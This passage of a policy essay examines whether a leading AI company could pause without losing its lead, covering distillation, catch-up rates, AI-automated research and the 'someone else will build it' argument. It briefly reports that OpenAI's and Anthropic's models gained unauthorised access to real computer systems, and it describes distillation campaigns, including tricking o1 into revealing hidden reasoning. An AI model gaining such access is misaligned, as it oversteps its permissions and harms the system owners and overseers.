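The company could also choose how to use the extra chips. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, shows that a developer restarting a year late could follow its original schedule with one-eighth of its computing power instead of half, and give much of the rest to safety research. If a rival were three months behind or already ahead, the company would be under pressure to use the chips to catch up instead.

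## Do followers slow down when the leader does?

How long a leader can pause without losing its lead depends mostly on how fast its rivals move once they have no leader to copy. Nobody has measured that speed, but there is evidence about the routes by which progress passes from a leader to its followers, and which of them would close if the leader stopped.

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) make the broadest claim, arguing that AI knowledge leaks so easily that a leader who speeds up "may well pull in competitors". Their oldest example is the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models. Google published it in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google. They accept that some technological leads last for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for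 printing the finest chips. Those leads depend on factories, capital and manufacturing skill that engineers find hard to write down, whereas AI methods spread through papers, online services and people who change jobs.

The transformer is a good example of a follower getting ahead with a leader's idea, but it is poor evidence about a pause. If Google had stopped all its AI research in 2018, OpenAI would still have had the paper. A pause can only keep from rivals what the leader has not yet released, so its effect on them depends on how much they draw on the leader's newest work and how much on work they already have.

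### Training on the leader's outputs

A developer that distils a competitor's model sends it many prompts and trains on the replies. Researchers originally used "distillation" more narrowly, for training a student model to learn the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next word. Companies don't show customers those probabilities, so a rival has to train on the finished text, but it still gets worked examples without paying experts to write them.

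American companies say that Chinese developers do this on a huge scale. On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo to a US House committee accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI also alleged that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models and had disguised the source of their requests. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, according to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*.

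Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese developers: MiniMax (over 13 million), Moonshot (over 3.4 million) and DeepSeek (over 150,000). Anthropic later accused Alibaba of more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. ThePrint reported that by September Anthropic was attributing more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba for May to July.

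All of these counts come from the companies themselves, and SCSP, an American policy group that favours stronger protection against distillation, notes that nobody has verified them independently. China's commerce ministry denied the allegations and said the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*. American developers do at least some distillation of Chinese models. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data.

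The number of exchanges is a crude guide to how much they helped. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open Olmo models, judged in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect. He estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The comparable set of examples for Olmo 3 had 20 billion, so this was enough to improve a model noticeably. He still doubted that distillation was crucial to the Chinese labs, or that anybody could convert its effect into months of lag.

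According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai) combined. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the computing a follower needs several-fold, which would narrow that gap without closing it. Part of the reason is that small models learn less from distillation. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. A distilled copy with 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, scored 72.6 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent. Distilled models may also do well on the tests their makers had in mind and worse elsewhere.

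The American government takes a much stronger view. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which don't establish how good the models would have been without distillation. They also list the American models that DeepSeek distilled up to mid-2025 to train R1 and another model, V3. Puzzlingly, the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, seven months after R1. DeepSeek may have used the later models for updates.

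A leader that paused would normally keep selling the models it had already released, so followers could go on learning from them until they caught up. But the leader would stop releasing better models to learn from, which followers evidently value. Anthropic says that when it released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which came out only weeks after Fable 5.

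But if one company paused, followers would still have other teachers. The agencies name variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok as sources. Tom's Hardware reports that developers also buy logs of other people's conversations with American models. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to serve as teachers.

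A follower can keep improving after it catches up with the model it learned from. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a post from a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that distilled examples mainly give a model a start. The large gains come afterwards from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. The model has to learn from its own attempts, so a rival's outputs can't replace them. Interconnects agrees and adds that Chinese labs are very good at this kind of training despite their shortage of chips.

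Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, written after a visit to most of the leading Chinese labs, predicts only a "temporary setback" if distillation ended. Independent developers such as Moonshot and MiniMax would be hurt most, because they are short of good data. China has few firms that sell expert-written training examples, and researchers there complained about the quality of those they had tried, but the market could supply better examples if labs were willing to pay. Interconnected expected labs inside large technology companies to need distillation much less, and took as a sign of this that Anthropic had not accused any of them. Anthropic has since accused Alibaba of more distillation than all the other labs it has accused combined. That doesn't prove Alibaba depends on distillation, but it makes the difference between the two kinds of company look less clear.

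### From o1 to R1

A leader can also help its rivals just by showing that something works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning model", which works through a problem at length before it answers. Researchers had long suspected that giving a model more computing power when it answers would improve it, but nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the idea would work at scale. OpenAI said little about its methods, but the release showed that the idea worked. Four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which could do the same. Arbel and Tokson consider this the most significant example of a leader pulling its rivals along, because o1 gave competitors a target they knew was achievable.

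Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners achieved soon after the first one did. It also cites AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team that knew only the outline of its design nearly reproduced it within seven months. The team's system scored 80.3 percent on a standard measure, against AlphaFold 2's 90.2, with perhaps half the computing power.

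DeepSeek also seems to have needed less computing than the leader. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about a tenth of the computation that went into o1, though it calls its figure for o1 a speculative guess. It is harder to tell whether DeepSeek needed only the knowledge that reasoning models worked, or also needed o1's outputs. OpenAI accused it of tricking o1 into revealing the reasoning that OpenAI hides from users. In testimony to Congress in April 2026, Mahmood said that DeepSeek's paper described using external data to improve R1. But *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* points out that the same paper describes a version trained by reinforcement learning alone, without any examples of reasoning to start from. That version was less efficient and somewhat erratic. DeepSeek could apparently have built a reasoning model without copying o1's outputs, even if those outputs helped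 it train the model it released.

DeepSeek took four months to catch up after seeing o1. To know how much o1 helped, we would also need to know how long DeepSeek would have taken without it. If it would have taken a year, seeing o1 made DeepSeek three times as fast over that stretch; if six months, only 1.5 times as fast. Nobody knows which is closer. OpenAI probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, which would make the true lag longer than four months.

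Anthropic may have been far quicker. Epoch AI reports, from word of mouth, that Anthropic rebuilt the technique within about two weeks of o1's announcement. If that is true, the company must already have been close to building it, and learned little from o1 beyond which of its projects to speed up. Keeping o1 secret would have gained OpenAI very little time over such a rival.

After R1, China lost some of the ground it had gained on the best American models. SCSP's reading of Epoch AI's index puts the gap between the two countries' best models at about 26 points in September 2023, three in January 2025 and nine by November 2025. These values are read off a chart, and SCSP warns that benchmark scores can't show how much of China's progress came from its own engineering and how much from distillation. Still, the pattern looks like a large gain from one cheap new method, after which the leaders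 drew away again.

If the leader stopped, this help would end more completely than distillation would, because rivals can't aim for a discovery that nobody has made or learn it from the leader's old models. The loss would matter most when the next advance is a surprise. But much of the progress since R1 has probably come from doing more of what o1 and R1 had already shown to work, and rivals can do that without a leader.

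### Papers, people and pressure

Methods also spread through publications and leaks. A pause wouldn't retract papers that are already out, and it would prevent few new ones, because frontier companies now publish much less than Google did in 2017. Copying goes in both directions. After R1 came out, Meta reportedly set up war rooms to work out how DeepSeek had built it.

Epoch AI doubts that copied methods matter enough to make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power. It cites an economic estimate that when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10 percent, a firm's own market value rises by 2 to 3 percent. Market value is a very indirect measure of AI capability. More direct evidence is that MiniMax and Zhipu use much more of their computing power on experiments than on final training runs, which they would have little reason to do if they could simply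 copy the leaders' methods.

Researchers who change employer take unpublished methods with them, which usually helps the companies with the most money. Epoch AI puts the pay of junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic at around $350,000 a year, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and notes that the vast majority of Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there. People also move the other way, for instance from OpenAI to the French company Mistral. If a leader that paused alone lost researchers, more of its knowledge would spread through hiring just as less spread by other routes. Other American companies would gain the most, since they pay well and many are in the same city.

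A striking release also changes what rivals and governments are willing to spend. After DeepSeek released R1, Baidu, one of China's largest technology companies, abandoned its commitment to closed models and cited DeepSeek as a motive. Arbel and Tokson argue that talk of a race can bring one about, because each country reads the other's investment as a threat and responds with more of its own. Drawing on a 2025 report by FP Analytics, Bauschard (2026) argues in *The Race to What?* that if Chinese leaders came to believe an American company was close to a decisive advantage, they might act against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before it was too late.

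A pause might increase the pressure on other American companies, although by this reasoning it should lower the pressure on everyone else. These companies have already committed money to building data centres, a programme that Epoch AI says is larger than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme were at their peaks, and they need customers to pay for it. If the leader stopped improving its models, they would have a chance to take its customers. The evidence here consists of anecdotes about single releases, in which a company moved forward, so it doesn't show what rivals do when a leader pauses.

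### The falling cost of catching up

Another way to look at dependence is to measure how quickly the training computation needed to match a leader's past results falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, does this for models from 2023 to 2025. For each level on the Intelligence Index, MIRI's researcher found the models that had reached that level with less training computation than any before them, and drew a line through them to see how fast the requirement fell.

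The median of these lines implies that the computation needed to match a given score falls 16-fold each year, and an average weighted toward the levels the researcher trusted most implies a 60-fold fall. MIRI expected a fall of about 20-fold the following year, with an 80 percent confidence interval from twofold to 200-fold. The standard earlier estimate, by Ho and colleagues in 2024, was about threefold a year, but it covered 2012 to 2023 and left out the later stages of training, where reasoning models make most of their gains.

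The table converts these rates into waiting times for a rival with a tenth of the computing power the leader used. In the last column, the rival's computing power also doubles every six months, the growth rate Gan assumed.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in the computation needed | Wait with fixed computing power | Wait with growing computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3-fold | 25 months | 11 months |
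| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 10 months | 7 months |
| MIRI, expected for the next year | 20-fold | 9 months | 6 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 7 months | 5 months |

MIRI's rates fit the measured Chinese lags of four to nine months better than the older estimate does. This fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because both the rates and the lags come largely from benchmark scores, and newer models are more likely to have trained with the benchmarks in mind. A commenter on the full version, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, thought the estimate was too high for similar reasons. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a range of several-fold to tenfold or more per year, and notes that changing the statistical assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold. It also suggests that better data may explain most of the fall.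 Some of that data may be the outputs of stronger models.

These rates describe developers catching up to a level that another developer has already reached. If the leader paused, its last model would keep getting cheaper to match, so followers would catch up on roughly the usual schedule. The rates don't show how fast followers would then move past that model.

### Which rivals would slow down

The other leading American companies would probably slow down very little. Epoch AI takes three months as a plausible length for a new training run, not counting the time needed to work out what the leader did. A company that is one to three months behind must have started most of its work before the leader's model came out. It could still pick up an idea from a new recruit, or adjust the last stage of training after seeing a competitor's release. But these companies have their own chips and researchers,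 and OpenAI and Google between them developed modern language models and reasoning models. Such a rival might even speed up if the paused company's staff and customers moved to it.

Chinese developers depend more on leaders, but not on any single one. They would slow noticeably only if all the leading American companies stopped, or if a company far ahead of the rest stopped. No company was that far ahead in November 2026.

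If all of them did stop, Chinese labs would have to find the next advances themselves, with less computing power. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* presents a University of Chicago team's finding that the largest past algorithmic advances took a great deal of computing power to develop and validate. If research speed grows with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, a lab with a tenth of the leader's computing power would do its own research at about a third of the leader's speed. Gan's main calibration puts China as a whole at about 13 percent of the leader's speed.

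Both figures may be too low. The tenfold gap is between Anthropic and two independent labs, and Alibaba or ByteDance can probably afford far more computing than either lab. Chinese companies publish their models and methods, so each could build on the others' work. DeepSeek has also invented efficient techniques. The people who know these labs best expect them to recover from losing access to American models, but those people were considering the end of distillation, not a world in which nobody was ahead. The evidence suggests that independent Chinese labs would slow down substantially if the whole American frontier stopped, and that the large technology companies would slow down less. It isn't precise enough to choose between a third and two-thirds of normal speed.

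## Will lags stay short once AI does much of the research?

The measured lags come from years when people did most of the work of building AI. If AI systems take over much of that work, progress could run several times faster, and the same lag would mean a larger gap in capability. At five times the old speed, a rival three months behind would trail the leader by as much capability as a rival fifteen months behind does at the old speed.

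Some forecasters take a speed-up of that size seriously. In a September 2023 talk, *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, Davidson guessed that AI able to do all AI research might make software progress about ten times as fast. He also guessed that software (better algorithms, data and ways of using models) had driven about half of recent progress, and computing power the rest. If software progress became ten times as fast and progress from computing power kept its old pace, total progress would be 5.5 times as fast. Davidson added that bottlenecks might prevent this.

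The small model of a pause still works under these conditions. Suppose the leader has just automated its research and now works at five times its old speed, an equally strong rival will reach the same point in three months, and the danger threshold is 12 months of work away at the old speed. The leader crosses the threshold after 2.4 months, before the rival has automated its research, and the rival crosses at month 5.4. If the leader pauses for three months, both cross at month 5.4. The pause delays the first crossing by three months, as it would have without automation, but here the delay more than doubles the time before anyone crosses.

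So faster research lengthens a lead, measured in months, only if the rival speeds up less than the leader does, or much later.

### How a lead could lengthen

A leader can use its newest model to develop the next one before anyone outside has access to it. Meanwhile, rivals have to use their own weaker models and can't distil the leader's. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's recent speed-up came from models it had kept for its own use, which finished training between July and October 2026.

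A rival with fewer chips may also gain less from automation. The table covers a case where the leader works at five times the old speed and the rival automates three months later. The lag on a given day is the time the rival would need to reach the leader's level on that day.

| Rival's speed after automating (old speed = 1) | Lag on the day the rival automates | Lag a year later |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 months | 3 months |
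| 4 | 3.8 months | 6.8 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 13 months |
| 2 | 7.5 months | 25.5 months |

*Illustrative numbers, not a forecast.*

Revenue could widen the gap further. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which a company with a more capable model earns more, spends the revenue on more chips and data, and uses them to make its next model better. They warn that relatively small gaps in technical skill between companies could lead to large gaps in what their AI can do.

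### What could keep leads short

The other leading companies are automating their research too. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding AI internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Amodei writes that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, which he says is starting to happen across the industry. If the main American companies automate within a few months of one another and gain about equally, the lags between them will stay about the same.

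Some steps in research are hard to automate, and these limit how far a leader can pull away. Under Amdahl's law, if AI does 80 percent of the work instantly and the other 20 percent takes as long as before, the work as a whole goes only five times as fast. Anthropic has already met this limit in a small way. As Claude wrote more code, human review became the slowest step, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports the company's finding that AI agents spend around 80 percent of their session time waiting for a person.

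Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" because AI will help with some parts of model-building more than others. It should help most where results are easy to check, such as making software run more efficiently. But a program that runs at 50 percent of its maximum efficiency can become at most twice as efficient. A leader that pulled ahead through such gains would slow down once it had used them up, and its rivals could then catch up by making the same gains.

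Chips are the other limit. Researchers need them to test new algorithms, and Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that recent algorithmic advances have worked best in very large training runs. If that continues, automated research could produce better algorithms faster than a company can buy the chips to use them. This would slow the leader, but it would slow a follower with a tenth of the chips more. Scarce chips would therefore tend to keep the big American companies close together and leave the independent Chinese labs further behind.

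Finally, an AI system's discoveries would be about as easy to copy or steal as a person's. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* says that American companies are far from being able to keep out a determined state, so China could get superhuman AI right after they do. Anthropic evidently thinks its methods would help others. When outside evaluators reported on its research in November, Anthropic removed much of their evidence. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing it risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

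### How much of the research AI already does

In September 2026 Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4 the AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August Claude worked at this level on 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at or above AL3, the level at which AI can do large parts of a task under close direction, and none was at AL5.

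To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how staff did the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. A company's own models may miss the same things the company does, and no outsider has repeated the rating. The index also measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If AI led only tasks that had never caused delays, the figure could reach 26 percent without much change in speed.

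The most direct evidence on speed is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

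METR compared Anthropic's benchmark scores before and after October 2025, using the company's own version of Epoch AI's index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since then (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, a three-month lag already amounts to nearly six months of progress at the earlier pace. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain it.

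These estimates are less certain than the interval suggests. With other reasonable choices of method, METR's figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. METR also thinks that causes other than AI contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found an acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which are a new method rather than a result of automation.

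Outsiders cannot fully check METR's conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that six weeks earlier Anthropic's own document on Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

Anthropic's staff report a much larger effect than the scores show. In informal polls and interviews, those using the strongest internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues also cite Anthropic's figure that engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. People tend to overestimate such gains, and more code doesn't necessarily mean better research. Even so, the gap between a twelvefold gain in productivity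 and a doubling of progress suggests that much of the gain is lost because AI doesn't speed up every step of the research.

### Does the acceleration feed itself?

A company can work twice as fast with AI's help and then stay at that speed. Its lead is more likely to run away if each improvement in AI speeds up the next one. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration, and define it as acceleration that would continue even if the company stopped adding staff and chips. It occurs when

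r × e × c > 1

Here r is the percentage by which algorithms improve when research effort grows by 1 percent. They set it at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. c is the number of points that better algorithms add to Epoch AI's index, about 6.5 for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency. e is the fractional increase in research effort from one more point on the index. With these values, e must exceed 0.15, so each extra point must make research about 15 percent more productive.

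Nobody has measured e directly. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, when AI gave engineers little clear benefit. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain. That works out to 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high. They conclude that the acceleration was not self-sustaining over that period, but they think e is rising and do not rule out that it will soon be high enough.

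METR's later poll supports the same conclusion. Staff reported a twelvefold gain, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. By the same arithmetic, a doubling would meet the 15 percent condition if the newer model scored no more than about five points higher. This is weak evidence because both gains are staff impressions, and a gain on people's own tasks overstates the gain in research as a whole.

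### More room to slow down, or a lead lost for good

Automation could make restraint safer for the leader. One rival in the table reaches only three times the old speed. Once that rival has automated, the leader could slow from five times the old speed to three and stay five months ahead indefinitely. Or it could stop completely for five months before the rival caught up. Before automation, it could have stopped for three.

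Against a rival that gains just as much from automation, a pause would set the leader back further than it does now. Suppose the leader stops for six months at the moment when it could have automated. The rival automates at month 3 and then works five times as fast, so by month 6 it is fifteen months of old-rate progress ahead. Without automation it would have been three months ahead. When the leader resumes, it works at the same speed as the rival, so it stays three months behind unless it can learn from the rival, which may keep its best models to itself, or buy more chips than the rival, which is probably earning more. Even short delays would lose more progress. At five times the old speed, Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model in research would give up 70 days of old-rate progress.

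On the evidence of late 2026, an American company that stops alone would probably lose its lead. Its closest rivals are only one to three months behind, have large supplies of chips and are automating their own research. The United States as a whole has a better chance of gaining room to slow down, because Chinese developers have fewer chips and depend more on models that American companies could keep private.

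### How to tell which is happening

The clearest test is to track both the lag in months and the gap in capability. At the recent rate of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a rival three months behind trails by 3.5 points. If the pace of progress doubles for both companies, the lag stays at three months and the gap grows to seven points. If the lag and the gap both grow, the leader is pulling away. If the gap stays at 3.5 points despite the faster pace, the lag shrinks to six weeks, and the rival is copying faster or has found another way to catch up.

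The lags measured in 2026 have not clearly lengthened, but they compare released models, and a lead from automation would appear first in unreleased ones. thezvi notes that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as a single jump with no change in the underlying rate, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when METR adds the internal models.

Evaluators would therefore need the dates on which several companies finished training their models, along with the scores. METR has so far done this kind of study only for Anthropic, so nobody yet knows whether OpenAI and Google have sped up as much. It would also help to know how long AI agents at each company wait for people, and whether any work has reached AL5, because a company that removed the human steps first could pull away quickly. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cautions that an extreme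 acceleration may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance, and that almost all the evidence comes from what companies choose to release.

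## Is "someone else will build it" a good reason to go on?

If one American company stopped work in late 2026, another would probably reach the same capabilities one to three months later. People inside the frontier companies give this as a reason to carry on, even when they think the work could end in disaster. Their full argument has four premises:

1. If the careful company stops, others will build dangerous AI anyway.
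2. They will build it about as soon.
3. They will be less careful.
4. A good outcome is more likely with the careful company in front.

Therefore the careful company should go on.

Rivals may well build the same thing soon and be just as careful. Suppose two companies are a month apart, train their models the same way and run the same safety tests. If the leader stops, the other company builds the same system a month later with the same care. Even a less careful rival could get the same outcome, because making AI safe might be so easy that a sloppy company manages it, or so hard that a careful one fails.

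The claim that rivals will soon build it supports, at most, the conclusion that stopping makes no difference. That is no reason to go on, because going on would make no difference either, and a company could stop merely because its staff were uneasy. Only the separate claim that stopping makes things worse is a reason to go on, and it needs all four premises. People often confuse the two claims, but a company that relies on the second can't also excuse itself by saying that its own work hardly matters.

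### Will others build it anyway?

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) questioned the first premise at a time when many people who feared an AI catastrophe dismissed slowing down as hopeless. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, listed valuable technologies that people have held back out of concern for safety or ethics, including human cloning, geoengineering and nuclear energy. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She also thinks that economic pressure is weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

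These cases show that a whole society can leave a profitable technology alone. They are weaker evidence about a single company, because laws, stigma or professional rules held back many developers at once. Several companies now have models near the frontier and data centres to pay for, so if one of them paused alone, the others would very likely carry on. That doesn't settle whether they would carry on after agreeing to stop.

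### Glover's weapons scientist

The philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed this excuse long before AI companies used it, in his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". In the authorised Polish translation, *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, Glover (2003) describes a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover remarks that if this excuse works, it is hard to find a wicked act it wouldn't cover, since somebody will always take the job of hired killer. He also thinks the argument is very hard to refute for anyone who judges acts by their consequences.

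Glover distinguishes this excuse from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. To answer that claim, he imagines a hundred armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch. The next week they have scruples, so each bandit takes a single bean from each of the hundred bowls. No bandit has noticeably harmed any villager, but the villagers have lost their lunches again. Glover's "principle of divisibility" assigns each bandit a hundredth of the harm.

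That principle answers a company's claim that its own contribution to the race is negligible, but not the claim that a rival will replace it. If one bandit stays away, each villager keeps a bean, unless another bandit takes it instead.

Glover responds to the case of the replaceable scientist by counting the side effects of taking or refusing the job. The scientist could do more useful research elsewhere. Refusing on principle might make weapons work slightly less respectable among his colleagues, and would let him campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and secretly works slowly to hold the programme back, the habit of deception may spread to the rest of his life. Some side effects, which Glover calls spirals, reinforce themselves, as in a run on a currency, where each sale lowers confidence and prompts more sales.

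Side effects don't always defeat the argument that someone else will do the work anyway. A scientist with no influence, a large family and few other job prospects might do less harm by taking the job, and Glover thinks we should accept the argument in such a case. He adds at the end of the paper that it may sometimes be better not to publish this conclusion.

Unlike this obscure scientist, a frontier company would make international news by pausing. It is also harder to replace. If the scientist refuses the laboratory's one post, someone else fills it. AI companies are all building already, so when one stops, there is one fewer builder. Suppose three companies each have an independent 5 percent chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance that at least one does is about 14 percent, and with two companies it is about 10 percent. The reduction would be smaller if the remaining companies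 hired the paused company's staff and took more risks.

### When a few months still count

A rival who would build the same AI about as soon might still build it slightly later. Glover distinguishes harms that happen entirely or not at all, such as losing an election by one vote, from harms that come in degrees, such as a power cut that lasts slightly longer. An AI catastrophe might be all or nothing, but its date can still move by a little or a lot.

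Grace points out that if a disaster would kill everyone, delaying it by a year gives the world eight billion more person-years of life. A three-month delay would give it two billion. If the chance of such a disaster is 10 percent, the expected gain from a three-month delay is 200 million person-years, even if nobody uses the time to make AI safer.

A delay also postpones the benefits. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year, so about 15 million die in three months. If AI would have given a fifth of those people another 20 years each, a three-month delay would lose 60 million years of life. With these invented numbers, the delay is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 3 percent. Counting people not yet born or using the three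 months to lower the risk would change the calculation.

A company can't prove that stopping would make no difference just by pointing to a close rival. It would have to show that the rival would arrive at the same time, or that the months of delay would be worth nothing.

### Does being replaceable remove responsibility?

Some philosophers reject Glover's whole approach because they think it matters who does a thing as well as what happens. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, who is offered a job in a chemical and biological weapons laboratory. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man with no scruples, who will probably pursue the research with more zeal. A careful AI company claims to be in almost exactly this position. Williams held that a morality of consequences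 tells George to accept, and that many people would doubt that this is the right answer.

Glover discusses a similar idea, which he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle after the Russian novelist. The principle is that a lie may come into the world, and even rule it, but not through me. Glover objects that other people may suffer so that I can keep my hands clean. He takes another of Williams's examples, in which a traveller can save nineteen prisoners from a firing squad by shooting a twentieth himself. Glover says we might admire the character of a man who could not bring himself to shoot and still think he decided wrongly.

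If rivals would cause a disaster that the careful company would prevent, stopping to keep its hands clean would be open to the same objection. But the traveller knows exactly how many people would die if he refused, while an AI company is guessing how its rivals would behave and how hard the safety problem is.

Derek Parfit's reply, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), stays closer to consequences. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither gunman made the victim worse off, since he would have died anyway. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. Two companies that each build a dangerous system because the other would are in much the same position as the gunmen. This is a reason to hold both responsible and to want an agreement between them, but it is less useful to a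 company that can't persuade the other to stop.

Whether a competitor would build the same system anyway may affect whether a company should continue. But it doesn't make the company less responsible for harm its own system causes, just as a hired killer is no less guilty because another killer wanted the contract.

### Would the next company be less careful?

When the leading AI company stops, the frontier passes to the next fastest company, which may be nearly as careful. The effect of stopping depends on how much the two companies differ in care, and the world's most reckless developer affects the result only if it is close to the front. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that stopping "hands the frontier to whoever is least worried about it", but that is true only if the next fastest company is also the least worried.

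Anthropic has presented itself as the more responsible company since its founders left OpenAI in 2021. Evidence from the summer of 2026 makes the difference look smaller. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that about a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack, Anthropic announced that its own models had also gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. According to Infobae, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's incidents were similar to OpenAI's but less serious, and that imperfect filtering of faulty training environments partly caused them.

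Amodei has also warned, in a passage thezvi quotes in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, that companies across the industry share training and alignment techniques, which may therefore fail together. If every leading company relies on much the same methods, it matters less which one is ahead.

The difference in care is probably larger between a closed American company and an open-weight developer, whose users can remove the safeguards, than between two closed American companies. But the other American companies are closer behind the leader.

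Every leading company can make this argument about the others. Elon Musk has said he helped found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. Anthropic's founders then left OpenAI, and Musk later started his own AI company. Each new company gave the others one more rival to point to, and so made it more likely that somebody would build the technology.

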